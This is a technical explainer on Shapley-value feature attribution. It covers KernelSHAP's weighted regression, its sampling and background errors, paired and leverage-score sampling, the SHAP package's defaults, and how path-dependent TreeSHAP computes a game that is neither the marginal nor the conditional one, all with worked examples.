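Another proof, in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023), solves the equations for the minimum in matrix form. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) uses the fact that the Shapley values and the regression solution are both linear in $v$, so it is enough to check games where one coalition has worth 1 and all the others have worth 0.

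Faigle and Grabisch prove that every rule that is linear in $v$ solves some least-squares problem, so a least-squares form is not in itself an argument for the Shapley value. For example, fitting all coalitions with equal weights, a free intercept and no constraints gives the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contributions over all coalitions equally. For the product of three features, with the same explicand and baseline as before, the Banzhaf value gives each feature 1/4 and the Shapley value gives each 1/3, and only the Shapley credits add up to the model's output of 1.

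### A worked example with three features

For $f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3$ with explicand $(1,1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0,0)$, we can find the Shapley values by averaging each feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. Feature 3 always contributes 1. Whichever of features 1 and 2 is added second contributes 1, and the other contributes 0. Each is second in half the orders, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

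With three features, the kernel gives every coalition of one or two features a weight of 1/3. The table compares each coalition's worth with the linear model's prediction when the coefficients are the Shapley values.

| Known features | v(S) | Fitted value | v(S) minus fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 3/2 | −1/2 |
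| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

We can check that these credits minimize the error by comparing features in pairs. The coalitions with feature 1 but not feature 3 have errors of −1/2 and 0, and those with feature 3 but not feature 1 have errors of 0 and −1/2. Both sums are −1/2, so moving a little credit between the two features does not reduce the error. The same holds for features 2 and 3 by symmetry. For features 1 and 2, the sums are also equal, at −1 each.

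We can also solve the problem directly. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so each gets some credit $a$, and feature 3 gets the remaining $2 - 2a$. The sum of squared errors is

$$2a^2 + 2(2a-1)^2 + 2(1-a)^2,$$

which has its minimum at $a = 1/2$, where it equals 1. An equal split, with $a = 2/3$, gives 4/3. The error never reaches zero because no linear model can reproduce the product $x_1x_2$. A poor linear fit is therefore no sign that the Shapley values are wrong.

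With four features, the kernel no longer gives equal weight to all the coalitions between the empty and full sets. For $f(x) = x_1x_2x_3 + x_4$, again with an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the first three features and 1 for the fourth. If we keep the constraints but weight those coalitions equally, the regression returns 5/16 for each of the first three and 17/16 for the fourth, even though the fourth feature adds exactly 1 to every coalition it joins.

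### The steps of the algorithm

With a background dataset of $m$ rows, KernelSHAP explains one prediction as follows:

1. **Choose coalitions.** With few features, use all of them. Otherwise, draw a sample that favours coalitions with large kernel weights.
2. **Splice.** For each coalition $S$, make a copy of every background row and overwrite the features in $S$ with the explicand's values.
3. **Average.** Run the model on the $m$ hybrids and take the mean output as $v(S)$.
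4. **Solve.** Fit the weighted regression to these means under the two constraints, and return the coefficients.

By default, the SHAP package evaluates at most $2M + 2048$ coalitions, enough to include every coalition for up to 11 features. With 20 features and 100 background rows, it runs the model on about 209,000 hybrids to explain one prediction. If step 1 includes only some of the coalitions, the credits also have sampling error.

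KernelSHAP uses each worth $v(S)$ to estimate the credit of every feature, whereas Shapley sampling estimates each feature's credit separately. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP therefore needed fewer model evaluations to reach similar accuracy.

There are two common ways to handle the infinite weights in step 4. The first sets $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and replaces one feature's credit with the total minus all the others, which leaves an ordinary weighted regression with $M - 1$ unknowns. The second replaces infinity with a large number, such as the 10,000 used in a brute-force version of KernelSHAP in the SHAP documentation. In its demonstration with a linear model of four features, the credits match those of the full program to eight decimal places. This is a weak test of the kernel because any positive weights recover the coefficients of a linear model.

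In matrix form, the second approach gives

$$\phi = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W\, \mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ lists the worths, $Z$ has a row for each coalition, consisting of a 1 for the intercept followed by the coalition's bits, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of weights. If the program has drawn its sample in proportion to the kernel, the sampled coalitions get equal weights in $W$, since the kernel has already affected how often each one appears.

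Since version 0.47.0, the package has by default selected ten features before the final fit and given the rest no credit. With more than ten features, the default output can therefore differ from the Shapley values even if the program evaluates every coalition.

### Why the splicing step decides the target

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, divide KernelSHAP into two parts, the regression and the estimate of $v(S)$. In the matrix formula, everything to the left of $\mathbf{v}$ depends only on the chosen coalitions and their weights, so, as they point out, a program can compute it once and reuse it for many explicands. The model, the data and the explicand affect the credits only through $\mathbf{v}$.

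The proof above doesn't restrict $v$ either, so if the regression uses every coalition, it returns the exact Shapley values of any game. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, state that their analysis of the regression applies to any method of filling in the absent features. The players need not be features. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values* uses the same regression with training examples as players to decide which data are worth keeping.

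The three-feature model shows the effect of the splicing step when the background dataset has two rows, $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The average prediction is 1, and the prediction for the explicand $(1,1,1)$ is 2. The standard program splices the explicand's known values into both rows. If only $x_1$ is known, the hybrids are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, with outputs of 0 and 2, so $v(S) = 1$. A program that estimated the conditional expectation would use only the rows that match the explicand on the known features, which here means only the second row whenever at least one feature is known.

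| Known features | Both rows (marginal) | Matching rows only (conditional) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 2 |
| x₃ only | 3/2 | 2 |
| any two | 3/2 | 2 |
| all three | 2 | 2 |

The regression returns 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 with the marginal worths, and 1/3 for every feature with the conditional worths. The difference comes entirely from which rows the program uses to fill in the absent features. Neither the regression nor sampling error contributes, because both calculations use all eight coalitions and the same weights.

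The standard program uses every background row for every coalition, so it estimates the marginal expectation. The independence assumption behind equation 11 of the 2017 paper applies only to this choice of rows. The regression doesn't depend on it, so Aas and colleagues could build conditional versions of KernelSHAP by replacing only the estimate of $v(S)$.

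## How accurate KernelSHAP is when coalitions are sampled

If the regression includes every coalition, KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values for the worths it is given. With 30 features there are more than a billion coalitions, so KernelSHAP has to use a sample. The worths are also estimates, because they are averages over a limited number of background rows. Sampling coalitions and limiting background rows cause separate errors, and reducing one does not reduce the other.

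### Coalition error and background error

Let $\phi^{B}$ be the exact Shapley values of the game that a background dataset $B$ defines. KernelSHAP's estimate $\hat\phi$ then differs from the marginal Shapley values by

$$\hat\phi - \phi^{\text{marg}} = \left(\hat\phi - \phi^{B}\right) + \left(\phi^{B} - \phi^{\text{marg}}\right).$$

The first bracket is the coalition error, which is zero once the program has evaluated every coalition. The second is the background error, which depends only on the rows in $B$. Since $\phi^B$ is an average over those rows, it is correct in expectation if they are a random sample of the data, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows.

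The earlier product model, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ with explicand $(3,2)$ and features of mean 1, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, isolates the background error, because two features have only four coalitions and the program can evaluate them all. Against a single background row $(b_1, b_2)$, the credit for $x_1$ is

$$3 + \tfrac{3}{2}b_2 - b_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}b_1b_2.$$

Over random rows, this has a mean of 2.75, which is the marginal Shapley value, and a standard deviation of 1.44. The standard error of the estimate is therefore 0.14 with 100 rows and 0.014 with 10,000. The conditional Shapley value, calculated earlier from worths of 1.5, 6, 3 and 6, is 3.75. Using more rows makes the estimate converge to 2.75, so it doesn't help a user who wants the conditional value.

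With more features, unregularized KernelSHAP also converges to the marginal Shapley values as the numbers of sampled coalitions and random background rows both increase, even if the features are dependent.

### Why coalitions should come in pairs

The model $f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3$, with explicand $(1,1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0,0)$, isolates the error from sampling coalitions. Its Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Suppose the program evaluates only the three coalitions with a single feature, whose worths are 0, 0 and 1. These add up to 1, but the constraint requires the credits to add up to 2. The regression splits the missing 1 equally among the three features and returns 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3. It gives too little to the first two features because no coalition in the sample contains both of them.

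Adding the complement of each coalition restores the exact answer, as expected, because with three features the sample then contains every coalition. But the exact answer does not require all of them. If we leave out $\{x_2\}$ and its complement $\{x_1, x_3\}$, the remaining two pairs still give 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

To see why, take a coalition $S$ and its complement $\bar S$, which always have the same kernel weight. The constraint fixes the sum of all the credits, so the credits on $\bar S$ are whatever those on $S$ leave over. The two squared errors then combine into one, in which the regression tries to match $\sum_{k \in S}\phi_k$ to the target

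$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(N) - v(\emptyset) + v(S) - v(\bar S)\right].$$

For the product $x_1x_2$, this target is 1 if $S$ contains both features, 1/2 if it contains one and 0 if it contains neither. A linear model with a credit of 1/2 for each feature fits these values exactly. An interaction between two features therefore causes no error if the sample contains enough different pairs to determine the credits.

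Adding complements doesn't always make the estimates exact when three features interact. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the target is 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 when $S$ contains zero, one, two and three of the features, and these points don't lie on a straight line. In the earlier model $f(x) = x_1x_2x_3 + x_4$, the Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the first three features and 1 for the fourth. The single-feature coalitions alone give estimates of 1/4 and 5/4. Adding their complements gives 3/8 and 7/8, which halves the errors.

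Pairing was a popular heuristic before anyone could fully explain why it worked. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) credits Mayer and Wüthrich with proving that paired KernelSHAP is exact when no interaction involves more than two features. The paper also proves that, for any game, paired KernelSHAP returns the same credits as a paired regression with an extra term for every pair of features. Because paired KernelSHAP doesn't fit those terms, it needs far fewer coalitions than the larger regression.

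*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason why paired sampling helps. Any game is the sum of an odd part, $\frac{1}{2}[v(S) - v(\bar S)]$, and an even part, $\frac{1}{2}[v(S) + v(\bar S)]$. The Shapley values of the even part are all zero, but it can still disturb the fit when samples are unpaired. Sampling each coalition together with its complement separates the two parts.

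### Bias and variance

An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to the right answer as the sample grows, and *unbiased* if its average over repeated samples is right at every sample size. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that KernelSHAP is consistent but could not establish whether it is unbiased. Apart from the constraint, the credits are $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$, where the matrix $\hat A$ records how often each pair of features appears together in the sampled coalitions, and $\hat b$ records the worths of the coalitions in which each feature appears. Both $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are unbiased, but it is hard to determine whether the credits are, because the expectation of an inverse multiplied by another random quantity has no simple form.

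The matrix doesn't depend on the model, so a program can calculate its expected value $A$ exactly. Covert and Lee used $A$ in place of $\hat A$ and obtained an estimator that is provably unbiased but much noisier, as a linear game shows. In such a game $\hat b = \hat A\phi$, so the randomness in $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ cancels, and KernelSHAP returns the exact credits as soon as it has enough different coalitions. With the exact $A$, the randomness in $\hat b$ does not cancel.

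Covert and Lee compared the estimators by explaining one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times with each. Variance made up nearly all of the error for both, and KernelSHAP's bias was negligible. They then explained 100 predictions from each of four datasets and counted the samples each estimator needed to reach a given accuracy. The table shows these counts relative to paired KernelSHAP.

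| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the bias therefore costs far more than the bias itself, while pairing saves a factor of about nine on average.

The original method does not indicate how many coalitions are enough. Covert and Lee found that KernelSHAP's variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, so halving the standard error takes four times as many. Users can therefore estimate the uncertainty from several small independent runs and scale it to the full sample. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation falls below, for example, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest credits. The resulting confidence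 intervals take the worths as given, so if the program uses a fixed background dataset, they include the error from sampling coalitions but not the error from sampling the background.

### Leverage SHAP and guarantees for finite samples

Consistency describes the limit of a large sample, so it doesn't bound the error after 2,000 coalitions. Musco and Witter addressed this with Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that draws coalitions in proportion to their *leverage scores* instead of their kernel weights. A leverage score is a standard measure of how much a single row can influence a regression. Computing these scores normally requires the whole matrix, which here has a row for nearly every coalition, but Musco and Witter proved that the score of a coalition of size $s$ among $M$ features is $1/\binom{M}{s}$.

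Leverage SHAP picks a size from 1 to $M-1$ with equal probability, then picks a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, about 30% of KernelSHAP's draws have exactly one feature known or exactly one absent, compared with 11% of Leverage SHAP's. Leverage SHAP adjusts the regression weights to compensate for the different sampling, so it still estimates the same Shapley values.

Its guarantee concerns the weighted squared error that the regression minimizes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated credits have an error at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible one. The number of coalitions this takes is of order

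$$M\log\frac{M}{\delta} + \frac{M}{\varepsilon\delta},$$

which for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ grows like $M \log M$, while the number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature.

A good fit is not quite the same as accurate credits. Musco and Witter also derive a bound on the credits themselves:

$$\sum_i \left(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i\right)^2 \le \varepsilon\gamma \sum_i \phi_i^2,$$

where $\gamma$ compares the error that remains at the true Shapley values with how much those values differ from one another. For a linear game whose credits are not all equal, $\gamma$ is 0. In the three-feature example it is 3, because the interaction is large and the credits are similar. On four real datasets with up to 12 features, the median ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. Calculating $\gamma$ requires the worth of every coalition, so someone who needs to sample can't know it.

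No practical method can guarantee that each credit is within, say, 10% of its true value for every game. Suppose the worth is 0 for every coalition except one. The credits of that coalition's members are not zero, but a program that can only query worths cannot detect this until it queries that coalition.

In tests on eight datasets, with between 5 and 160 coalitions per feature, Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the SHAP package's KernelSHAP. The ratio varied from 5% to 75%. Halving the squared error lowers the typical error by about 29%, so the improvement is more modest than it may sound. Pairing mattered more than the new sampling distribution. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 10 coalitions per feature, the mean relative squared errors were:

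| Method | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's distribution | 0.118 | 0.026 |
| Leverage SHAP's distribution | 0.067 | 0.014 |

The package's own version, which also uses pairs, had an error of 0.023.

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave KernelSHAP a finite-sample guarantee soon afterwards. It analysed a family of estimators that includes KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and the unbiased version. When coalitions are drawn independently, the bound for the regression estimators depends on the largest ratio of a coalition's leverage score to its probability of selection. With 20 features, that ratio is 19 for Leverage SHAP's distribution and about 35 for KernelSHAP's. KernelSHAP's ratio is larger by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so its heuristic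 sampling is not far from Leverage SHAP's better-founded distribution.

In their experiments, sampling by leverage scores did slightly better than the alternatives, but they also constructed a game where another distribution was clearly better. The bounds show how the error grows with the number of features. However, users can't get an error bar for a particular explanation from them, because the bounds contain quantities that depend on all the worths, and the paper acknowledges that users can't calculate these quantities.

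### Replacing the linear fit

KernelSHAP's accuracy depends on how closely a linear model fits the worths. A more flexible function $g$ may fit them better, but its Shapley values won't generally equal those of $v$. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct for the difference using additivity:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g).$$

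The method fits $g$ to the sampled worths, calculates its Shapley values exactly and estimates the second term, the correction, by sampling. In the three-feature example, the poor fit from single-feature coalitions gave credits of 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3, so the correction would have to be 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3. A better $g$ leaves smaller errors to correct, which lowers the variance of the estimate.

The correction is biased if it is estimated on the same coalitions used to fit $g$, because the fit has already adjusted $g$ to them. Witter and colleagues avoid this with *cross-fitting*. They split the sample into ten parts, fit $g$ on nine, and estimate the correction on the tenth. They repeat this with each part held out and average the results. This gives an unbiased estimator without the large increase in variance of Covert and Lee's version. Without cross-fitting, the correction for a linear $g$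 is always zero, and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP.

With boosted trees for $g$ and 40 coalitions per feature, the mean squared error over eight datasets was 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With small samples, the trees had too few coalitions to learn from and did worse than KernelSHAP. For the datasets with 30 or more features, the models being explained were themselves random forests, which probably favoured a tree-based $g$. For the smaller datasets, they were neural networks.

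*PolySHAP* instead adds interaction terms to the regression and divides each fitted interaction equally among its features. Because pairing already accounts for two-feature interactions, PolySHAP improves on it only once it includes three-feature terms. With 100 features there are 161,700 such terms, so the method can include only a few of them.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which fits only the odd part of the game and uses boosted trees to find the interactions worth including. With about 100 coalitions per feature, OddSHAP had a lower error than Leverage SHAP on all eight of their benchmarks. The regression-adjusted method with trees did better than OddSHAP on two of them, one with text and one with images.

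All these methods fix how they sample before evaluating any worths, and they treat coalitions of the same size alike. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the worths evaluated so far to choose each new pair of coalitions. It picks the pair that a statistical model of the game predicts will most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version of this idea could take hours or days to choose coalitions, and ShapleyOG cuts that time by a factor of up to 1,634. Given equal total time, it is more accurate on average than the fixed schemes when each worth takes at least about a tenth of a second to evaluate and a few thousand evaluations suffice. For faster models, the time is better spent evaluating more coalitions with a fixed scheme.

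None of this work changes the Shapley values being estimated, which still depend on the value function. For example, the *PolySHAP* experiments on tabular data used the game that the original TreeSHAP algorithm solves, whose value function is neither the marginal nor the conditional expectation.

### The settings in the SHAP package

The SHAP package implements KernelSHAP in a class called KernelExplainer, whose settings affect both errors. KernelExplainer pairs each random coalition with its complement. It also starts with the smallest and largest coalitions, which have the largest kernel weights, and includes every coalition of a given size as long as the budget covers them all. The coalitions of those sizes are then not chosen at random.

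With up to 11 features, the default budget covers every coalition, so sampling adds no error. With 20 features, the budget is 2,088 evaluations. The program includes all 40 coalitions with one feature known or one absent, and all 380 with two known or two absent. There are 2,280 coalitions with three known or three absent, more than the 1,668 evaluations left, so the program uses those evaluations on random draws from the remaining coalitions, of which there are about a million. Repeated runs can therefore give different credits.

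The default also provides fewer coalitions per feature as features are added, falling from about 104 with 20 features to 22 with 100 and only 4 with 1,000. A user with many features can raise the `nsamples` setting, and can roughly estimate the error from sampling coalitions by comparing a few runs with different random seeds.

The default selection of ten features can cause an error that more coalitions won't fix. Suppose 12 features each add about 1 to a prediction, and the program evaluates every coalition. The values for the ten features it keeps must still add up to 12, so each gets about 1.2, and the other two get 0. If only a few features matter, though, selection can help by suppressing noise in the others.

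Older versions of the package selected features only when they had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions, so the same code can give different explanations after an upgrade. Setting `l1_reg` to 0 turns feature selection off, as Chen, Seshadri and colleagues did when they compared the package with exact Shapley values.

KernelSHAP's running time is proportional to the number of background rows, and the package warns users who supply more than 100. It has two functions for reducing that number. `shap.sample` takes a random subset, which adds variance but leaves the credits correct on average. `shap.kmeans` groups similar rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre, weighted by the number of rows in the cluster. By default, it also rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value of that feature in the data. This keeps binary features binary, but the centre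 may still be a combination of values that never occurs.

For a linear model, unrounded centres give the same credits as the full data, but for other models they can introduce a bias. In the three-feature example with background rows $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, the marginal credits are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Replacing the two rows with their unrounded centre $(1/2, 1/2, 1/2)$ changes the credits to 3/8, 3/8 and 1/2. Their sum rises from 1 to 1.25 because the model's output at the centre is 0.75, while its average output over the two rows is 1. Using more clusters reduces this bias, but evaluating more coalitions does not.

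## Path-dependent TreeSHAP and the quantity it computes

If a model consists of decision trees, a program can compute the worths directly from the trees instead of running the model on hybrid inputs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that does this. It needs no background dataset and has no error from sampling coalitions. It computes exact Shapley values, but generally for a game that is neither the marginal nor the conditional one.

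A decision tree routes each input from the root to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each node above the leaves compares one feature with a threshold to select the next branch. Random forests average the outputs of many trees, and gradient-boosted models add them. Shapley values are additive, so a feature's credit in a sum of trees is the sum of its credits in the individual trees. It is therefore enough to explain one tree at a time.

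A second version of TreeSHAP, which does use a background dataset, came later. The original is now known as *path-dependent TreeSHAP*.

### Following one branch or averaging over two

Algorithm 1 of the 2018 paper calculates the worth of a single coalition $S$. It relies on each node's *cover*, the amount of training data that reached the node, which tree libraries store with the model. The steps are:

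1. Start at the root with a weight of 1.
2. At a split on a known feature, follow the explicand's branch and keep the weight.
3. At a split on an absent feature, follow both branches, and multiply the weight on each by that branch's share of the node's cover.
4. Multiply the value of every leaf reached by its weight, and add up the results.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 rows and two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both features are 1 in 400 rows and 0 in another 400, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each occur in 100 rows. The model is a tree that returns 1 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. It splits on $x_1$ first. If $x_1 = 0$, the input reaches a leaf with value 0. If $x_1 = 1$, the tree splits on $x_2$. The explicand is $(1,1)$.

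With no features known, half the weight goes to $x_1 = 1$, because 500 of the 1,000 rows went that way. Of those 500 rows, 400 went to $x_2 = 1$, so the worth is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, the average prediction. If only $x_1$ is known, the algorithm follows $x_1 = 1$ with full weight and then averages over $x_2$, so the worth is 0.8. If only $x_2$ is known, the algorithm averages at the root. Half the weight ends in the leaf for $x_1 = 0$, and the other half follows $x_2 = 1$ to the leaf with value 1, so the worth is 0.5. With both features known, the worth is 1.

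The Shapley values of this game are 0.45 for $x_1$ and 0.15 for $x_2$. They add up to 0.6, the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

### Handling all coalitions at once

Running Algorithm 1 for every coalition takes time of order $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $M$ the number of features. Algorithm 2 computes the same credits in time of order $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the maximum tree depth, because a leaf's weight is a product with one factor for each feature on the path to it.

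Take a leaf $\ell$ with value $\nu_\ell$, and let $F_\ell$ be the set of features that the path to it splits on. For each such feature $j$, let $z_j$ be the product of the cover shares at the splits on $j$ along the path. Let $o_j$ be 1 if the explicand would take the path's branch at all of those splits, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} \nu_\ell \prod_{j \in F_\ell \cap S} o_j \prod_{j \in F_\ell \setminus S} z_j.$$

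*QuadraSHAP* (2026), a more recent paper on fast Shapley computation, uses this product form as its starting point for trees.

By additivity, each leaf can be treated as a separate game. Features that aren't on its path are null players in that game, and leaving them out does not change anyone else's Shapley value. Only the $d$ features on the path remain. When feature $i$ joins a coalition, its factor changes from $z_i$ to $o_i$, so the leaf gives it a credit of

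$$\nu_\ell\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\, c_k,$$

where $c_k$ adds up the products of the other features' factors over all coalitions with $k$ of those features known.

Lundberg and colleagues explain that the algorithm has to track coalitions of different sizes separately because the Shapley weight depends on coalition size. A single running total would lose the information needed to weight them. With three features on a path, for example, the weights for coalitions of size $k = 0, 1, 2$ are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3.

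The totals $c_k$ are the coefficients of $y^k$ in a polynomial, the product of $(z_j + o_j y)$ over the other features on the path. Each bracket offers a choice between leaving feature $j$ absent, for a factor of $z_j$, and including it, for a factor of $o_j$ and one more power of $y$. Two procedures keep this polynomial up to date:

- **EXTEND** multiplies in the bracket for a new feature as the algorithm moves down a branch.
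- **UNWIND** divides a bracket out again. If a path splits on income a second time, UNWIND removes the old bracket for income, and EXTEND puts back one that covers both splits. At a leaf, UNWIND removes the bracket of each feature in turn to find that feature's credit.

The actual program stores the coefficients with the Shapley weights already multiplied in, but the principle is the same.

In the tree above, only the leaf for $(1,1)$ has a non-zero value. Its factors are $z_1 = 0.5$, $z_2 = 0.8$ and $o_1 = o_2 = 1$, so the full polynomial is

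$$(0.5 + y)(0.8 + y) = 0.4 + 1.3y + y^2.$$

The coefficients are the total worths of the coalitions with zero, one and two features. To find the credit for $x_1$, UNWIND removes the first bracket, which leaves $0.8 + y$. With two features on the path, coalitions of size zero and size one each get weight 1/2, so the credit is $(1 - 0.5) \times (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.45$. Removing the second bracket instead gives $(1 - 0.8) \times (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.15$ for $x_2$.

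Each call to EXTEND or UNWIND takes at most about $D$ steps, and each leaf needs at most $D$ calls to UNWIND, which gives the factor of $D^2$. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, $TLD^2$ is about $10^8$, while $TL2^M$ is about $10^{36}$. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model of this size.

In the printed pseudocode, the loop in EXTEND uses the path length before the new feature is added, but the calculation needs the length afterwards. The SHAP documentation includes a readable Python version that implementers can use as a reference.

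### A game that matches neither target

Lundberg and colleagues present Algorithm 1 as an estimate of the conditional expectation $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The example is small enough to check this claim. The table also includes a second tree, which computes the same function but splits on $x_2$ first.

| | Tree splitting on x₁ first | Tree splitting on x₂ first | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
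| v(none) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| v(x₁) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| v(x₂) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Credit to x₂ | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two features are interchangeable in the function, the data and the explicand, so the marginal and conditional Shapley values are both 0.3 for each feature. TreeSHAP gives three times as much credit to the feature the tree splits on first as to the other. Its game mixes marginal and conditional expectations. In the first tree, the worth of $x_1$ alone is the conditional expectation, and the worth of $x_2$ alone is the marginal one.

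The error is in how the algorithm weights the leaves. According to the 2018 paper, each leaf's weight is the proportion of the training samples matching $S$ that fall into it. If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, 500 rows match, and 400 of them reach the leaf for $(1,1)$. The weight should be 0.8, but the algorithm gives 0.5 on the first tree, because the cover shares at the root come from all 1,000 rows rather than the 500 with $x_2 = 1$.

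More training data would not help. The example already uses the exact proportions, so there is no sampling error to remove.

### Two trees for one function

The tree's structure can also determine whether a dummy feature gets any credit. With the same data and explicand, let the model be $f(x) = x_1$. A tree that splits only on $x_1$ gives credits of 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. A tree that needlessly splits on $x_2$ first, and then on $x_1$ in both branches, gives credits of 0.35 and 0.15. When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the algorithm follows that branch, where 80% of the rows have $x_1 = 1$, so the worth of $x_2$ alone rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

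In this example, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the marginal Shapley values for the first tree and the conditional ones for the second, although both trees make the same prediction for every input. A feature gets zero credit from any tree that never splits on it, but it can get credit from a tree that does, even if its value never changes that tree's output.

Needless splits like this one can occur in practice. Random forests typically consider only a random subset of the features at each node, so $x_1$ may not be available at the root.

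Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, constructed a case where a training algorithm could easily produce either of two trees for the same model. The model's two features range over a square. It returns 2.03 in the bottom half, 1 in the upper left quarter and 2 in the upper right. One tree splits first on the vertical feature $x_2$, and the other on the horizontal feature $x_1$. With the probabilities in their example, the two first splits are almost equally good by the usual training criteria.

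The upper left quarter contains 27% of the data. For any explicand there, the three calculations give:

| Calculation | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, tree splitting on x₂ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| TreeSHAP, tree splitting on x₁ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal Shapley values, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

The feature that lowers the prediction most is $x_1$ for one tree and $x_2$ for the other. This matters in regulated uses such as US lending, where, as Filom and colleagues note, lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. Here the main factor would depend on an arbitrary detail of training.

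Path-dependent TreeSHAP violates *implementation invariance*, the axiom that an attribution method should give equal credits to models with identical outputs. Marginal and conditional Shapley values both satisfy this axiom because they depend only on the model's outputs and the data distribution.

This failure weakens the original argument for TreeSHAP. Lundberg and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for an older method by Saabas, which moves down the tree from the root and credits the change in the average prediction at each split to the feature used there. They compared two models of disease risk. The first returns 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The second adds 10 to that score if the patient has a cough, and its tree splits on cough first instead of fever.

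Cough matters more in the second model, but for a patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method lowers the credit given to cough from 40 to 25, while TreeSHAP raises it from 30 to 35. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that TreeSHAP has the consistency property from the 2017 paper.

However, their example puts equal numbers of patients in all four combinations of symptoms, so the features are independent. With the dependent data used earlier, TreeSHAP can make the same kind of error. The tree for $x_1x_2$ that splits on $x_1$ first gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.45. If the model is changed to $x_1x_2 + 0.1x_1$, which relies on $x_1$ more, and its tree splits on $x_2$ first, the credit for $x_1$ falls to 0.185. The theorem behind the consistency claim still holds, because changing the tree also changed the cooperative game whose Shapley values TreeSHAP computes.

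### Where the conditioning gets lost

The chain rule of probability shows which information the algorithm discards. A path to a leaf is a series of events $A_1, \dots, A_K$, one for each split. Given the known features, the probability of reaching the leaf is

$$P(\ell \mid X_S = x_S) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(A_i \mid A_1, \dots, A_{i-1},\, X_S = x_S).$$

If split $i$ is on a known feature, its factor is 1 or 0, which Algorithm 1 computes correctly. If the split is on an absent feature, the algorithm substitutes the cover share, which estimates $P(A_i \mid A_1, \dots, A_{i-1})$. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the "path dependency issue" and describe it as an assumption that the splitting variable is independent of all the others. The assumption is strictly weaker than that, because the cover share is still conditional on every split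 higher up the path and leaves out only the additional information from the known features.

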